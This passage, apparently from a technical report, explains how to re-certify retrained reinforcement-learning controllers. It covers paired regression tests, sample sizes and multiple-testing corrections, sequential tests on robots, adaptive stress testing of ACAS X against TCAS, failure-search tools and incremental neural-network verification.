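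The most successful policy fell from 80.3% to 66.9% success, a net loss of 13.4 points. It failed in 1,336 episodes that it had solved before and succeeded in 264 that it had not. The policy with the smallest net loss, 11 points, lost the largest share of its successes because it had originally solved only 26.1% of the episodes. The same can happen after retraining, so a small fall in the success rate of a weak cell may mean that the controller now fails in most of the episodes it used to solve there.

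### How many runs a claim needs

A perfect score in a small cell is weak evidence. If a controller fails with probability f in each run, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that f is below some limit, n has to be large enough to make this probability at most 5% when f is at the limit:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

At 95% confidence, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure. Fifty runs can show at best that the rate is below 5.8%. The old controller's 50 successes in 50 runs therefore don't quite demonstrate a true success rate of 95%, which would take 59 runs without a failure.

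The number of runs required grows in proportion to the number of cells. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 separately in each of 40 cells takes 40 × 2,995 runs, or about 120,000. A controller with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 74% chance of completing the runs for a single cell without a failure, but will probably fail about 12 times across all 40.

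A practical plan therefore allows some failures. With one permitted failure, a cell needs about 4,740 runs to support the same claim. The team must choose this plan before the runs begin. If it plans 2,995 runs, sees a failure and then continues to 4,740, it gives the controller two chances to pass, and the claim no longer has 95% confidence.

Most teams can do that many runs only in simulation, and only for the cells where a failure would be serious. In the other cells they have to accept a weaker claim or combine similar cells. Combined results support a claim only about the average failure rate. For example, 2,995 runs without a failure spread over 40 cells come to about 75 per cell, which is too few to rule out a much higher failure rate in a single cell.

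### Testing many cells at once

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in up to 5% of cases where nothing has changed. If a team tests 40 unchanged cells and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

On average, two cells will appear to have changed. *Holm's correction* keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m cells, it compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. If four cells have p-values of 0.01, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two cells count as changed and the procedure stops at the third.

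The correction makes real regressions harder to detect. If five cases break in a cell and none are fixed, a one-sided test for losses gives p = (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, which is low enough if the team tests only one cell. With 40 cells, the first limit is 0.00125, which requires ten broken cases, so a fall from 50 successes to 41 would not be flagged.

For a safety decision, missing such a fall in pass rate is usually worse than investigating a false alarm. Instead of applying Holm's correction, the team can flag every cell with p below 0.05 and retest the flagged cells on fresh scenarios. If nothing has changed, the team will retest about two cells out of 40, and the chance that any cell is flagged both times is about 10%. Holm's correction is more useful when the team wants to state publicly which cells have changed. With either method, a cell whose pass rate is below its floor still fails,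 whatever its p-value.

### "No significant difference" and "no worse"

A team that approves every controller without a significant loss makes approval easier by testing less, because small tests rarely produce significant results. Suppose the new controller breaks four cases in a cell of 50 and fixes none. The p-value is (1/2)⁴, or about 0.06, so the loss is not significant. But the data are compatible with a true loss of up to 17 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the team hasn't shown that the controller stays within a margin of, say, 2 points.

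The burden of proof must lie with the new controller. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, a study of medical software with co-authors from the US Food and Drug Administration, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) start from the hypothesis that a modified model is unacceptable, and approve the model only if they can reject that hypothesis using the test data. For a controller with a margin of 2 points, the hypothesis is that performance in the cell has fallen by 2 points or more. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*.

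A cell passes the test with 149 scenarios if the new controller breaks none of them. If 4% of cases change, half for the better and half for the worse, the team needs about 620 scenarios per cell for an 80% chance of passing. Forty cells would need almost 25,000, which again limits the method mainly to simulation.

In the 1,000-scenario example, the new controller passes a non-inferiority test on the overall pass rate. The observed gain is 1 point with a standard error of about 0.7, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate has not fallen by more than about 0.1 points. The team can truthfully report that the controller is no worse overall, even though it now fails more than a third of the scenarios in one cell.

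### Stopping early on real robots

Tests on physical robots often have only 10 to 60 trials per policy, because somebody has to reset the scene after each one. Teams are tempted to check the results and add trials if the difference is not yet significant, but each extra check adds another chance of a false positive. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulation that an ordinary test, repeated after each new trial, gives false positives more often than its stated error rate.

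Their own method, STEP, lets the team check the results after every trial. The team first sets the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials, N. A program then works out whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts for the two policies. It spreads the permitted error evenly across the trials, so with a 5% limit each trial may add up to 0.05/N. If the counts are still too close after N trials, the test is inconclusive.

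In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel. An early version of its policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP needed only 19 trials of each to find the later one better. When the researchers raised the limit, N, from 50 to 500, it needed 23, so a much higher limit added few trials. Smaller differences still take many trials to detect. In a task of putting a carrot on a plate, two policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and none of the methods tested could establish which was better.

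STEP uses only the number of successes for each policy, so it can't use the pairing or show which cases regressed. It can also stop as soon as the new policy is clearly better overall, before every cell has had enough trials. For re-certification, a team would have to apply it to each cell separately and test for losses as well as gains.

A later method, N-SCORE, also works with partial scores, such as the share of a task that the robot completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running value X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials with scores r₀ for the old policy and r₁ for the new one, both between 0 and 1, they update it:

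X_new = X_old · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier trials. With ξ = 0.5, r₀ = 0.4 and r₁ = 0.9, X grows by a quarter. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The team can therefore stop when X reaches 20 and report an improvement with an error rate of at most 5%. In tests on robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size. To test for a regression, the team swaps r₀ and r₁. Partial scores can speed up the comparison, but a robot that completes 90% of a trip has not reached the patient, so the floors should still apply to the task metric.

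### When designers fit the test suite

Suppose designers train 20 policies that each have a true success rate of 97%, test them all on 1,000 hidden scenarios and keep the one with the highest score. If the results are independent, the winner will score about 98% on average, although it is no better than the others. If the designers also adjust the reward after each result, the gap between the winner's score and its true success rate can grow further.

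Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing test data can inflate measured accuracy. They generated data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half of the data for training and kept the other half, the *holdout*, for testing. Their simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined them into one model. The model appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the holdout, even though the analyst had used the holdout only to choose attributes.

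The simplest remedy is the rule in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) that a final test set should be used only once or kept completely hidden from the developer. New scenarios are easy to produce if a simulator can generate them, but rare real incidents are harder to replace. The new scenarios also have to differ enough from those in training. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes reported accuracies above 90% for robot policies largely to memorisation of the training set.

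Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* lets developers consult the same data many times but limits what they learn from it. For a controller, the visible scenarios could take the place of the training data and the hidden ones the place of the holdout. The algorithm compares the success rates on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the visible rate, so the designers learn only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden rate with some random noise, and it can do this only a fixed number of times. In Dwork and colleagues' experiment with random labels, the algorithm prevented the false result of 63%.

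The guarantee requires a large holdout and scenarios drawn at random from the conditions of use. A suite with many hand-picked edge cases does not meet the second requirement. The experiment also used a smaller threshold and less noise than the proof requires. A threshold of 4 points would be too coarse for a cell with a margin of 2 points, because a loss of 3 points could go unreported.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for classification models that separates the team that owns the test set from the team that develops the models. The owners set a condition, such as a gain of at least 2 points over the old model, and state how many versions they want to test. The system calculates how many examples they need, tests each version and raises an alarm when the test set is used up. The developers can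 then use the old set in their own work.

The number of examples depends heavily on what the developers learn. To measure the accuracy of a single model to within 1 point with 99.99% reliability, the basic formula asks for

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(10,000) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 46,000

where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of a wrong result. For 32 versions without any feedback to the developers, δ has to cover 32 tests, and n rises to about 63,000. If the developers see "pass" or "fail" after every version, their next step can depend on all earlier results. There are up to 2³² possible histories, and n rises to about 157,000. A compromise is to replace the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then the developers have seen only failures, so 63,000 examples are again enough.

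These figures are for the worst case of how developers might use each result. When the old and new models differ on at most 10% of examples, Renggli and colleagues need only about 29,000 examples without feedback and 67,000 with it, even though they compare two models instead of measuring one. A targeted fix will often stay within that 10% limit.

Reporting a result for every cell reveals much more than reporting a single verdict. With 40 cells and 32 versions, the same worst-case formula gives about 4.5 million examples. A team can avoid this by diagnosing failures on visible scenarios and reporting only one overall verdict from the hidden ones. If it must tell the designers which hidden cell failed, it should replace that cell's scenarios before the next test.

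Feng and colleagues also release only one result per version, and they limit the chance of ever approving an unacceptable version. They divide the permitted error among all the tests that might take place. When a version passes, its share goes to later tests, much as the significance thresholds in Holm's correction rise after each significant result. With test sets of the size common in medicine, this method approves more good updates than a fixed division does.

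### Deciding on a mixed result

In the 1,000-scenario example, the new controller fixes 28 cases and reduces one cell to 64%. The designers should explain the result but not decide alone whether to accept it, because they want their fix accepted. Whoever is responsible for the controller's safety in use should make the decision, such as a hospital's safety officer for the care robot or a release board at a larger company. If the change affects a legal approval, the regulator must also agree. The record should include the tested file, the results for each cell and the reasons for the decision. Waymo (2020) describes checking after deployment whether its vehicles meet the metrics on which their approval was based. Others can do the same only if they have recorded their own approval metrics.

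Rejecting the new controller requires no further tests, but it leaves the old one in use with the failure that prompted the fix. The decision-maker has to judge whether that is acceptable for now. If it isn't, the old controller may need an override or a restriction that keeps it out of the situation in which it fails.

A revision makes sense when the cause of the regression is clear. The designers might add stored runs from the affected cell to the training data or narrow the condition under which a reward term applies. This produces a new policy, so the evaluation starts again with all cells, including those that passed this time. It also needs new hidden scenarios for any cell whose failure the designers know about.

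The owner can also narrow the approved envelope by excluding the affected cell. The controller must then reliably recognise when it is in the cell or about to enter it, and have something safe to do there. Users have to know about the restriction and be able to work within it. If the old controller still runs, it could take over in that cell, where it passed all 50 scenarios. Together the two controllers would pass 998 of the 1,000 scenarios, provided that switching between them causes no failures. The team has to test the combination too, especially on trips that cross the cell's boundary, because it is a new controller.

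The owner can accept a documented loss only if the cell stays above its floor and within its margin. A pass rate of 64% is below every floor used so far. A fall from 500 successes to 495 in a larger cell might be acceptable with a margin of 2 points. The owner still has to look at the five broken cases, since a late arrival and a collision each count as one failure. The decision also depends on how often people use the controller in that cell and whether the same people benefit from the fix. A patient whose robot now comes late from the living room gains nothing from faster trips in other homes. If the owner accepts the loss, the record should state its size, the people it affects and a date for reviewing it. Later versions must still match the original 500 successes, within the margin.

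## Searching for failures that the fixed tests do not contain

Engineers build a regression suite mostly from what they know about the old controller. If the old care robot stayed too long in the kitchen, the suite has many trips from the kitchen and fewer from the living room, where the robot never had trouble. The new controller may fail in the living room only when the battery is low and a door is half open, and the suite may have no scenario that combines those conditions. Betten and colleagues found in Breakout that tests one policy fails can be easy for another.

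Adding random scenarios helps only with fairly common failures. If a new failure occurs in 1 of 1,000 random runs, a set of 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of containing it. If it occurs in 1 of 100,000, the chance is 1%. Engineers can therefore also use a search program, which runs the controller, measures how close the controller came to failing, and uses the result to choose the next scenario.

### Searching for a likely failure

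Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a search method that they used on prototypes of ACAS X. A search that may do anything finds failures too easily. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid that collision. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely run that ends in failure. The *disturbances* are whatever varies by chance in the simulation, such as the wind or a pilot's manoeuvres. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and p(xₜ | sₜ) its probability in state sₜ, the objective is to

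maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)

subject to sₙ, the last state, being a failure

The search is a reinforcement learning problem in which the program chooses the disturbances instead of the controller's actions. It receives a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step, and these rewards sum to the logarithm of the product above. At the end it receives a large reward R_E if there was a failure, or −d if there was none, where d is the *miss distance*. For aircraft, d is the smallest distance between them during the run. A narrow miss scores better than a wide one, so the search can improve before it has found any failure.

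The ACAS X prototype was a compiled program whose internal state Lee and colleagues could not read. Their search controls only the random seeds. Each simulated second has its own seed, which determines all the random draws in that second, so the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter. A *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of such sequences. At a point it has visited N times, it picks the seed with the highest value of

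Q + c · √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward that followed this seed, n is how often the search has tried it, and c sets the weight of exploration. The second part favours seeds that the search has rarely tried. New seeds join the choice as N grows, about 25 by the hundredth visit with the settings in these experiments. When the search leaves the known part of the tree, it completes the run with random seeds.

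The method found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none.

### Running two systems side by side

To find regressions, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, extended the search to situations in which the new system fails and the old one does not. It works as follows:

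1. Two simulators start from the same encounter. They are identical except that one contains the system under test and the other the baseline.
2. At every step, the search algorithm chooses one seed and gives it to both simulators.
3. Each simulator returns the probability of its step, whether a failure has occurred and, at the end, the miss distance.
4. A single score combines the results of both, and the search uses it to choose later seeds.
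5. After a fixed number of runs, the program returns those with the highest scores.

Let f₁ be 1 if the system under test fails and 0 if it does not, d₁ its miss distance and p₁ the probability of its disturbance at a given step. With f₂, d₂ and p₂ for the baseline, the score of a run is

G = R_E · (f₁ − f₂) − d₁ · (1 − f₁) + d₂ · (1 − f₂) + Σ(log p₁ + log p₂)

where the sum runs over all steps. The rest of the score depends on which system fails:

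| System under test | Baseline | Score without the probability terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | R_E + d₂ |
| Passes | Passes | d₂ − d₁ |
| Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Passes | Fails | −R_E − d₁ |

If both systems fail, the two rewards cancel, so the search gets little reward for finding such scenarios. If neither fails, the score still rises as the aircraft in the first simulator get closer together.

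Once one system alerts and the other does not, the same seed can lead to different manoeuvres in the two simulators. Part of the difference in outcome may then come from the simulated pilots rather than the advice they received. Engineers can check this by rerunning the encounter from that point with other seeds.

### ACAS X against TCAS

Lee and colleagues tested an ACAS X prototype against TCAS version 7.1. They took 2,700 starting encounters from a statistical model of US airspace based on radar data, with aircraft positioned where a near mid-air collision was likely. For each encounter, they ran a search of 3,000 runs, each lasting up to 50 simulated seconds. They report that one search took three hours on a single processor, which makes 8,100 processor hours in total. They kept the ten best paths from each search, or 27,000 in total. Of these, 28 contained a near mid-air collision, and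 those 28 came from only 10 of the starting encounters.

Lee and colleagues examined these cases and judged them all operationally rare. Some showed the disadvantage of ACAS X's later alerts. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second towards another in level flight. The climbing aircraft received ACAS X's advisory to level off too late. TCAS alerted both aircraft earlier, and they passed safely. The simulated pilots take five seconds to respond to a first advisory, during which an aircraft climbing at 80 feet per second gains 400 feet.

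In another case, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. They crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond to ACAS X. The system then strengthened its earlier advice, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS, which issued no advisory in this encounter, there was no near collision. Alerting later spares pilots many unnecessary advisories, so the designers have to weigh such encounters against far more common ones.

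These cases show that the prototype did worse than TCAS in some simulated encounters, but not how often this would happen in flight. The ratio of 28 to 27,000 is not a failure rate, because the search targeted failures and could return up to ten paths from the same start. Lee and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, with TCAS as the system under test and ACAS X as the baseline, and found 39 near mid-air collisions from 22 starting encounters. The result agrees with random simulations, which do estimate the risk. In one set of 75 million encounters, a near mid-air collision was 17% less likely with ACAS X. For re-certification, running the search in both directions gives examples of cases that the change broke and cases that it fixed.

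The search found no failure from the other 2,690 starting encounters, but this does not prove that they are safe. Lee and colleagues state that when a search returns no near mid-air collision, either none is reachable from that start or the algorithm missed it. The statistics for random tests don't apply, because 3,000 runs chosen by a search are not a random sample. A team can roughly gauge how sensitive its search is by running it on a controller with a known regression. If the search misses that regression, finding no failures in the new controller is very weak evidence that it is safe.

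The search was also limited to failures that the simulator could produce. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always followed an advisory after a fixed delay. Lee and colleagues added a penalty for paths in which a pilot accelerated hard against an advisory during that delay, because the ACAS X team already knew about this problem and wanted other examples.

The experiment compared ACAS X with TCAS, but engineers could use the same method to compare two ACAS X tables, one from before a change of costs and one from after it. Lee and colleagues name regression testing as one of the method's uses.

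### Tests in hard and sparsely tested conditions

Many search tools use the controller's reward as a guide, because low reward often means failure is close. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that well-trained controllers earn high reward almost everywhere. In their pole-balancing task, every successful run scores exactly 500, so the reward cannot show which runs nearly failed.

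Prior Random Testing begins with the starting conditions that engineers expect to be hardest, then spreads later tests as evenly as possible. For each variable, such as the pole's starting angle, it places the next test in the widest gap left by existing tests. With tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next ones would go at or near 1 and then 0.5. The method requires no records of earlier runs.

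Lin and colleagues tried it on four controllers that each failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. They measured the average number of tests each method needed to find the first failure. MDPFuzz is an existing tool that relies partly on reward.

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random tests | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 70 | 533 | 616 |
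| Driving up a hill | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Walking like a human | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

The reward guided the search very well in the hill task, because low-reward runs surrounded the failures. In pole balancing, MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random selection. These counts also exclude the 2,000 passing tests that Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz to start from.

Lin and colleagues examined other controllers for the first three tasks. They found clusters of failures near the expected hard conditions, whichever algorithm had trained the controller, and isolated failures elsewhere. A regression suite that covers the edges of the operating envelope probably already contains the hard conditions. The even spread of tests may therefore be more valuable for re-certification, since a fix can also damage performance in easy conditions.

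Prior Random Testing examines one controller at a time, so engineers also have to run the old controller on every failure it finds. Lee and colleagues consider this two-step procedure weaker than a differential search, because the first step ignores the old controller. That step may spend most of its effort on failures that both controllers share.

### Metamorphic tests

Lin and colleagues cite research by Eniser and others in which controllers that passed a hard test sometimes failed an easier version of it. *Metamorphic testing* checks for such contradictions between related runs. If the care robot reaches the bed in time with a chair in the corridor, it should also do so without the chair. If it doesn't, engineers can tell that the failure was avoidable without working out the best route themselves.

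A metamorphic test compares one controller's behavior in two situations. To find regressions, engineers can run the same pairs of situations on the old and new controllers and look for pairs that only the new one gets wrong.

### A challenger trained on test records

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, do compare two policies, but neither is an earlier version of the other. Their tool, Delta, first searches for outright failures, such as a robot falling over, and records every run. It then trains a second policy, the *challenger*, on these records alone. Finally it runs both policies from the same starting conditions and reports an issue when

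R(challenger) > R(tested controller) + δ

where R is the total reward of a run and δ a threshold, which He and colleagues set to zero. In five standard simulations, Delta reported an average of 2,518 issues per simulation.

Many of these issues may be trivial. In a hill-driving task, the car loses one point per step, so arriving a single step later than the challenger counts as an issue. Delta reported about 3,750 issues there, but they fell into only about 58 small regions of starting conditions. In a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, Delta reported about 5,450 cases in which the challenger did better, even though the challenger's average score was slightly lower than the tested controller's (−84.2 against −81.3). Because the search looks only for cases where the challenger does better, it can make a controller look inferior to a policy that is no better overall.

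The design would suit re-certification if the old controller took the challenger's place. Engineers would also have to compare the two controllers on the task metric instead of the reward and use their margin as the threshold δ.

### Predicted failures, stale labels and replays

Searching takes a long time if every run needs a slow simulator. *Surrogate* methods use a trained model to predict which tests will fail and run only the most promising ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, train a *world model*, a network that predicts step by step how a run will unfold, on the log that the controller's training left behind. For a possible starting condition c, the model generates K imagined runs and calculates the score

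s(c) = average over the K runs of Σ P(run ends at step t) · (failure score at step t)

where the sum is over all steps of a run. If an imagined run has an equal chance of ending at step 1, with a failure score of 0.2, or at step 2, with 0.8, it contributes 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.5.

Xu and colleagues allowed each method 50 real simulator runs. In a parking task, the best searches with DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures, compared with 11.2 for the best searches with other surrogates. The averages were 21.5 and 17.6 in a task of keeping a humanoid robot upright, and 12.2 and 6.8 in a driving task. The difference for the humanoid robot could be due to chance (p = 0.10). In the parking task, 50 random tests found an average of 0.5 failures.

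The training log contains many *stale labels*, results that no longer hold for the finished controller. A policy keeps changing during training, so it may later handle a start that it failed early on. When Xu and colleagues repeated logged starts with the final policy, 2.0% of the results changed in the parking task, 7.9% in the humanoid task and 10.0% in the driving task. A much larger share of the recorded failures changed. In the parking task, the log recorded about 118 of the repeated starts as failures, and the final policy passed 71 of them. It also failed 20 starts that had passed before.

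Retraining can make any stored result from the old controller out of date. A surrogate trained on those results predicts where the old controller would fail. The retraining log is more recent, but its early entries also describe policies that no longer exist. Engineers should count a predicted failure only after reproducing it in the simulator with the frozen new controller.

Xu and colleagues also warn that many searches start from recorded failures and change them slightly, and that some return the original failure. Earlier evaluations counted these replays as discoveries. Xu and colleagues counted a failure as new only if its starting condition differed from that of every recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. Under this rule, two DreamTest searches that began with known failures in the driving task found only 3.8 and 4.7 new ones, while choosing the highest-scoring candidates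 from 3,000 fresh ones found 12.2. Starts that differ only in the fourth decimal place may still trigger the same fault, so Xu and colleagues also grouped failures by how the runs unfolded. In re-certification, the regression suite already repeats known failures, so the search should use its runs to look for new ones.

DreamTest, like Prior Random Testing, examines a single controller, so engineers have to repeat its new failures on the old one.

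### Adding a discovered failure to the regression suite

Engineers should first replay the failure on the frozen new controller, using the stored starting condition and seeds, and then run the old controller from the same start. If the old controller passes, the situation is solvable and the case counts as broken, so it belongs in the evidence for the release decision. If both fail, the weakness predates the fix, though it may still be serious enough to act on. The engineers then need other evidence that a controller could have succeeded. For three of their tasks, Lin and colleagues supplied separate controllers that could pass the failed tests.

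The engineers also need to know how common the failure is. The search cannot tell them this, but they can estimate the failure rate near the discovered case by running random simulations that vary the speeds, positions and timing. These runs may also show that several discovered failures have the same cause. The 28 near mid-air collisions with ACAS X came from ten starting encounters, so adding all 28 as separate tests could give a few problems too much weight.

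Engineers then add one or two examples from each group, with some nearby variations, to the separate part of the suite for past failures. Storing the seeds is not enough to preserve an example for later versions of the controller. If a later version alerts a second earlier, the rest of the encounter changes, and the old seeds may produce different manoeuvres. Engineers should therefore also record what made the encounter difficult, such as an aircraft that turns while climbing at 80 feet per second, so that they can recreate it.

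If a team retrains the controller to remove the discovered failure, it needs to search again. The team should set the number of starting conditions and runs before each search and report both with the result. Otherwise it could find no failures just because it searched less.

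## How much of the evaluation must be repeated

The computing for a full re-evaluation can be inexpensive, although engineers who have changed a single reward term may object to the cost of running paired tests in every cell and searching again for failures. Lu and colleagues' formal verification of the underwater vehicle took about 130 processor-hours. They checked the regions in parallel, so 100 processors could finish in about 80 minutes. At an assumed price of 5 cents per processor-hour, the verification would cost $6.50. The search that compared ACAS X with TCAS took 8,100 processor-hours and would cost about $400.

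Physical trials cost much more, because they need people and equipment. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a neural network to steer a small aircraft towards another drone using a camera. Training a new policy took several hours of computing, but testing one in the air took 20 engagements. Some of these involved a second aircraft, and each aircraft had a pilot who had to take over before the two collided.

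Computing time also grows with the number of candidates. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies during their project. Verifying 120 policies for the underwater vehicle would take 15,600 processor-hours. Computing time is therefore a good reason not to run the full evaluation on every candidate, but a much weaker reason to skip simulated tests of the one controller that will go into use.

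### Small tests during training and the full set before release

Engineers can run a small test suite at every training iteration and the full evaluation only on the final candidate. Lu and colleagues did this in their repair method. The simulations between rounds took about 50 seconds on average, and the slow verifier ran only before and after the repair.

Screening with a small suite before the full evaluation is sound as long as the small suite serves only to discard candidates. One cell clearly below its floor is enough to reject a controller, but approval requires acceptable results in every cell. The full evaluation must also use the exact file that the team will install. A team can meet both conditions after a reward change, because neither depends on what the engineers changed.

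The small suite can easily miss a regression. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenarios, the new controller fixed 28 cases and broke 18, all in one cell. A random tenth of those scenarios has an 85% chance of including at least one broken case. But on average it includes 1.8 broken cases and 2.8 fixed ones, so the result would probably look like an improvement. If the controller had broken only five cases, the sample would have about a 41% chance of including any of them. Drawing a few scenarios from every cell ensures that each cell is tested, but two or three runs in a cell reveal only a large loss.

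Teams can stage physical tests in a similar way. Van Hamersveld and colleagues first had software draw a stationary target into the camera image, then a moving one, and used a real aircraft last. The interceptor passed through the stationary target in five of six attempts, came within 3 metres of the moving one in four of eight, and intercepted the real aircraft in three of six. With a real target, a miss could come from the controller or from the program that detects drones in the image. The virtual targets made failures easier to interpret because they took that program out of the test.

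### Selecting tests by the impact of the change

In ordinary software, engineers often skip tests that a change cannot affect. If they edit only the function that plans a route, a test that never calls this function runs the same instructions as before, so its old result still holds. This works when engineers can trace which tests use the changed part. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) points out that edits to a program are often local, whereas most updates to a neural network alter parameters across one or many layers. Practically every test of the controller uses those parameters, so engineers following the same rule would have to rerun practically all of them.

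It may seem enough to repeat only the tests in which the changed reward term applies. For an exactly computed table, there is one case where this is correct. Suppose the engineers add a penalty in certain states, and the old policy π never enters them from a given starting point. Then, for any other policy π′,

V_new(π) = V_old(π) ≥ V_old(π′) ≥ V_new(π′)

where V_old and V_new are the expected totals from that starting point under the old and new rewards. The first two are equal because π never pays the penalty. The next step holds because π was the best policy before, and the last because a penalty can only lower a total. The old behaviour is therefore still the best from there, and unless another policy ties with it, the recomputed table will keep it. A care robot that starts in the corridor and never touches the living-room rug has no reason to change its route when the engineers penalise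 crossing the rug.

One recorded run is not enough to show "never", because the claim has to cover everything that could happen by chance from that start. The argument also fails if the change makes some states more attractive. Suppose the engineers leave the reward for the rug unchanged and give the robot 8 points for each trip through the corridor. From the living room, crossing the rug takes four steps and totals −4, while the route through the corridor takes eleven steps and now totals −3. The robot switches to the corridor, although its old route never went there. Reducing an existing penalty can have the same effect.

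With a neural network, the argument fails for penalties as well. It holds only if training finds the best policy, and it leaves out the effects of shared parameters and the random seed. Engineers can still use their knowledge of the reward change to decide which tests to run first, because if the controller clearly fails one of those, they don't need to run the others.

Comparing the finished controllers is a safer way to select tests. Engineers feed the new controller the observations recorded during an old run. If it chooses the same action at every step, a new run from the same start must be identical, because each action leads to the same next state and observation as before. The old result then carries over without another simulation. This requires records of everything the controller observed and a simulator that repeats runs exactly, which the driving simulator CARLA did not always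 do. The method works after a reward change because it compares the controllers' decisions, whatever caused them to differ.

How much repeated testing the method avoids depends on the length of the runs. If the old and new controllers disagree on one decision in 1,000, independently at each step, a run of 50 decisions has a 95% chance of staying the same, but a run of 500 has a 61% chance. Controllers that output an exact steering angle will differ slightly at almost every step, so the method is better suited to controllers that choose from a short list, such as a collision-avoidance system with a few advisories.

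Differential verification compares two networks over a whole region of inputs, not just recorded observations, by calculating the largest possible difference between their outputs. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) explains that ordinary verifiers struggle to do this precisely. Differential methods give tighter bounds when the networks have the same architecture and similar parameters, because they track the differences layer by layer. Suppose the old controller's preferred action outscores the next best by at least 0.3 points throughout a region, and no score differs by more than 0.1 between the networks. The lead can shrink by at most 0.2, so the new controller chooses the same action everywhere in that region. For a whole run to stay the same, the choices must match in every region it passes through.

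### Reusing earlier proofs

A proof about the old network does not directly apply to the new one, but a verifier can use it to decide where to begin. Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, works with verifiers that prove a property by splitting it into cases. In their example, the property is that a network's output plus 14 is never negative when its two inputs are between 0 and 1. The verifier first calculates a lower bound of −7 for this sum. The true minimum may be higher, so the verifier has neither proved the property nor found a counterexample.

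The verifier then picks a neuron and considers two cases, because each neuron in this network passes a positive signal on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once the verifier assumes which case applies, it can calculate a more accurate limit. It keeps splitting until it has proved every remaining case. In the example, this produces a tree of nine cases, five of which are at the ends of the branches.

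For an updated network, IVAN starts with those five final cases and skips the four that the verifier had to split last time. A tree with n cases has (n + 1)/2 final ones, so the number of checks falls by almost half if the same splits still work. IVAN also removes splits that contributed little to the old proof, which reduces the example to three checks. If IVAN can't prove a case for the new network, it splits that case further.

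The result is therefore valid for any new network with the same architecture. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification as also assuming that the old and new networks have similar parameters, but for IVAN this similarity affects only the time saved.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on networks whose parameters they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for a set of small networks that stand in for the tables of ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Properties that were easy to prove took slightly longer with IVAN.

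They then changed every parameter at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as a fresh proof on all five image classifiers. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of them, and on one it took almost twice as long. A short fine-tuning run after a small reward change may leave the parameters similar enough for IVAN to save time. Retraining from scratch almost certainly won't, because a new random seed alone gives the network different parameters. None of these experiments involved a reward change, so the likely time saving after one is unknown.

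Engineers can guarantee that the old cases still suffice if they train only the last layer and change it very little. Ugare and colleagues show that this holds if

δ ≤ m/(c · h)

where δ is the size of the change to the last layer's weights, m is the amount by which the old proof cleared its threshold, c is the size of the weights that the property puts on the outputs, and h is the largest possible size of the signals entering the last layer. (Each size is the square root of a sum of squares.) With m = 2, c = 1 and h = 20, the change may be at most 0.1. The engineers can check this with a single division, but a fix that stays within such a narrow limit may not be enough to remove the failure.

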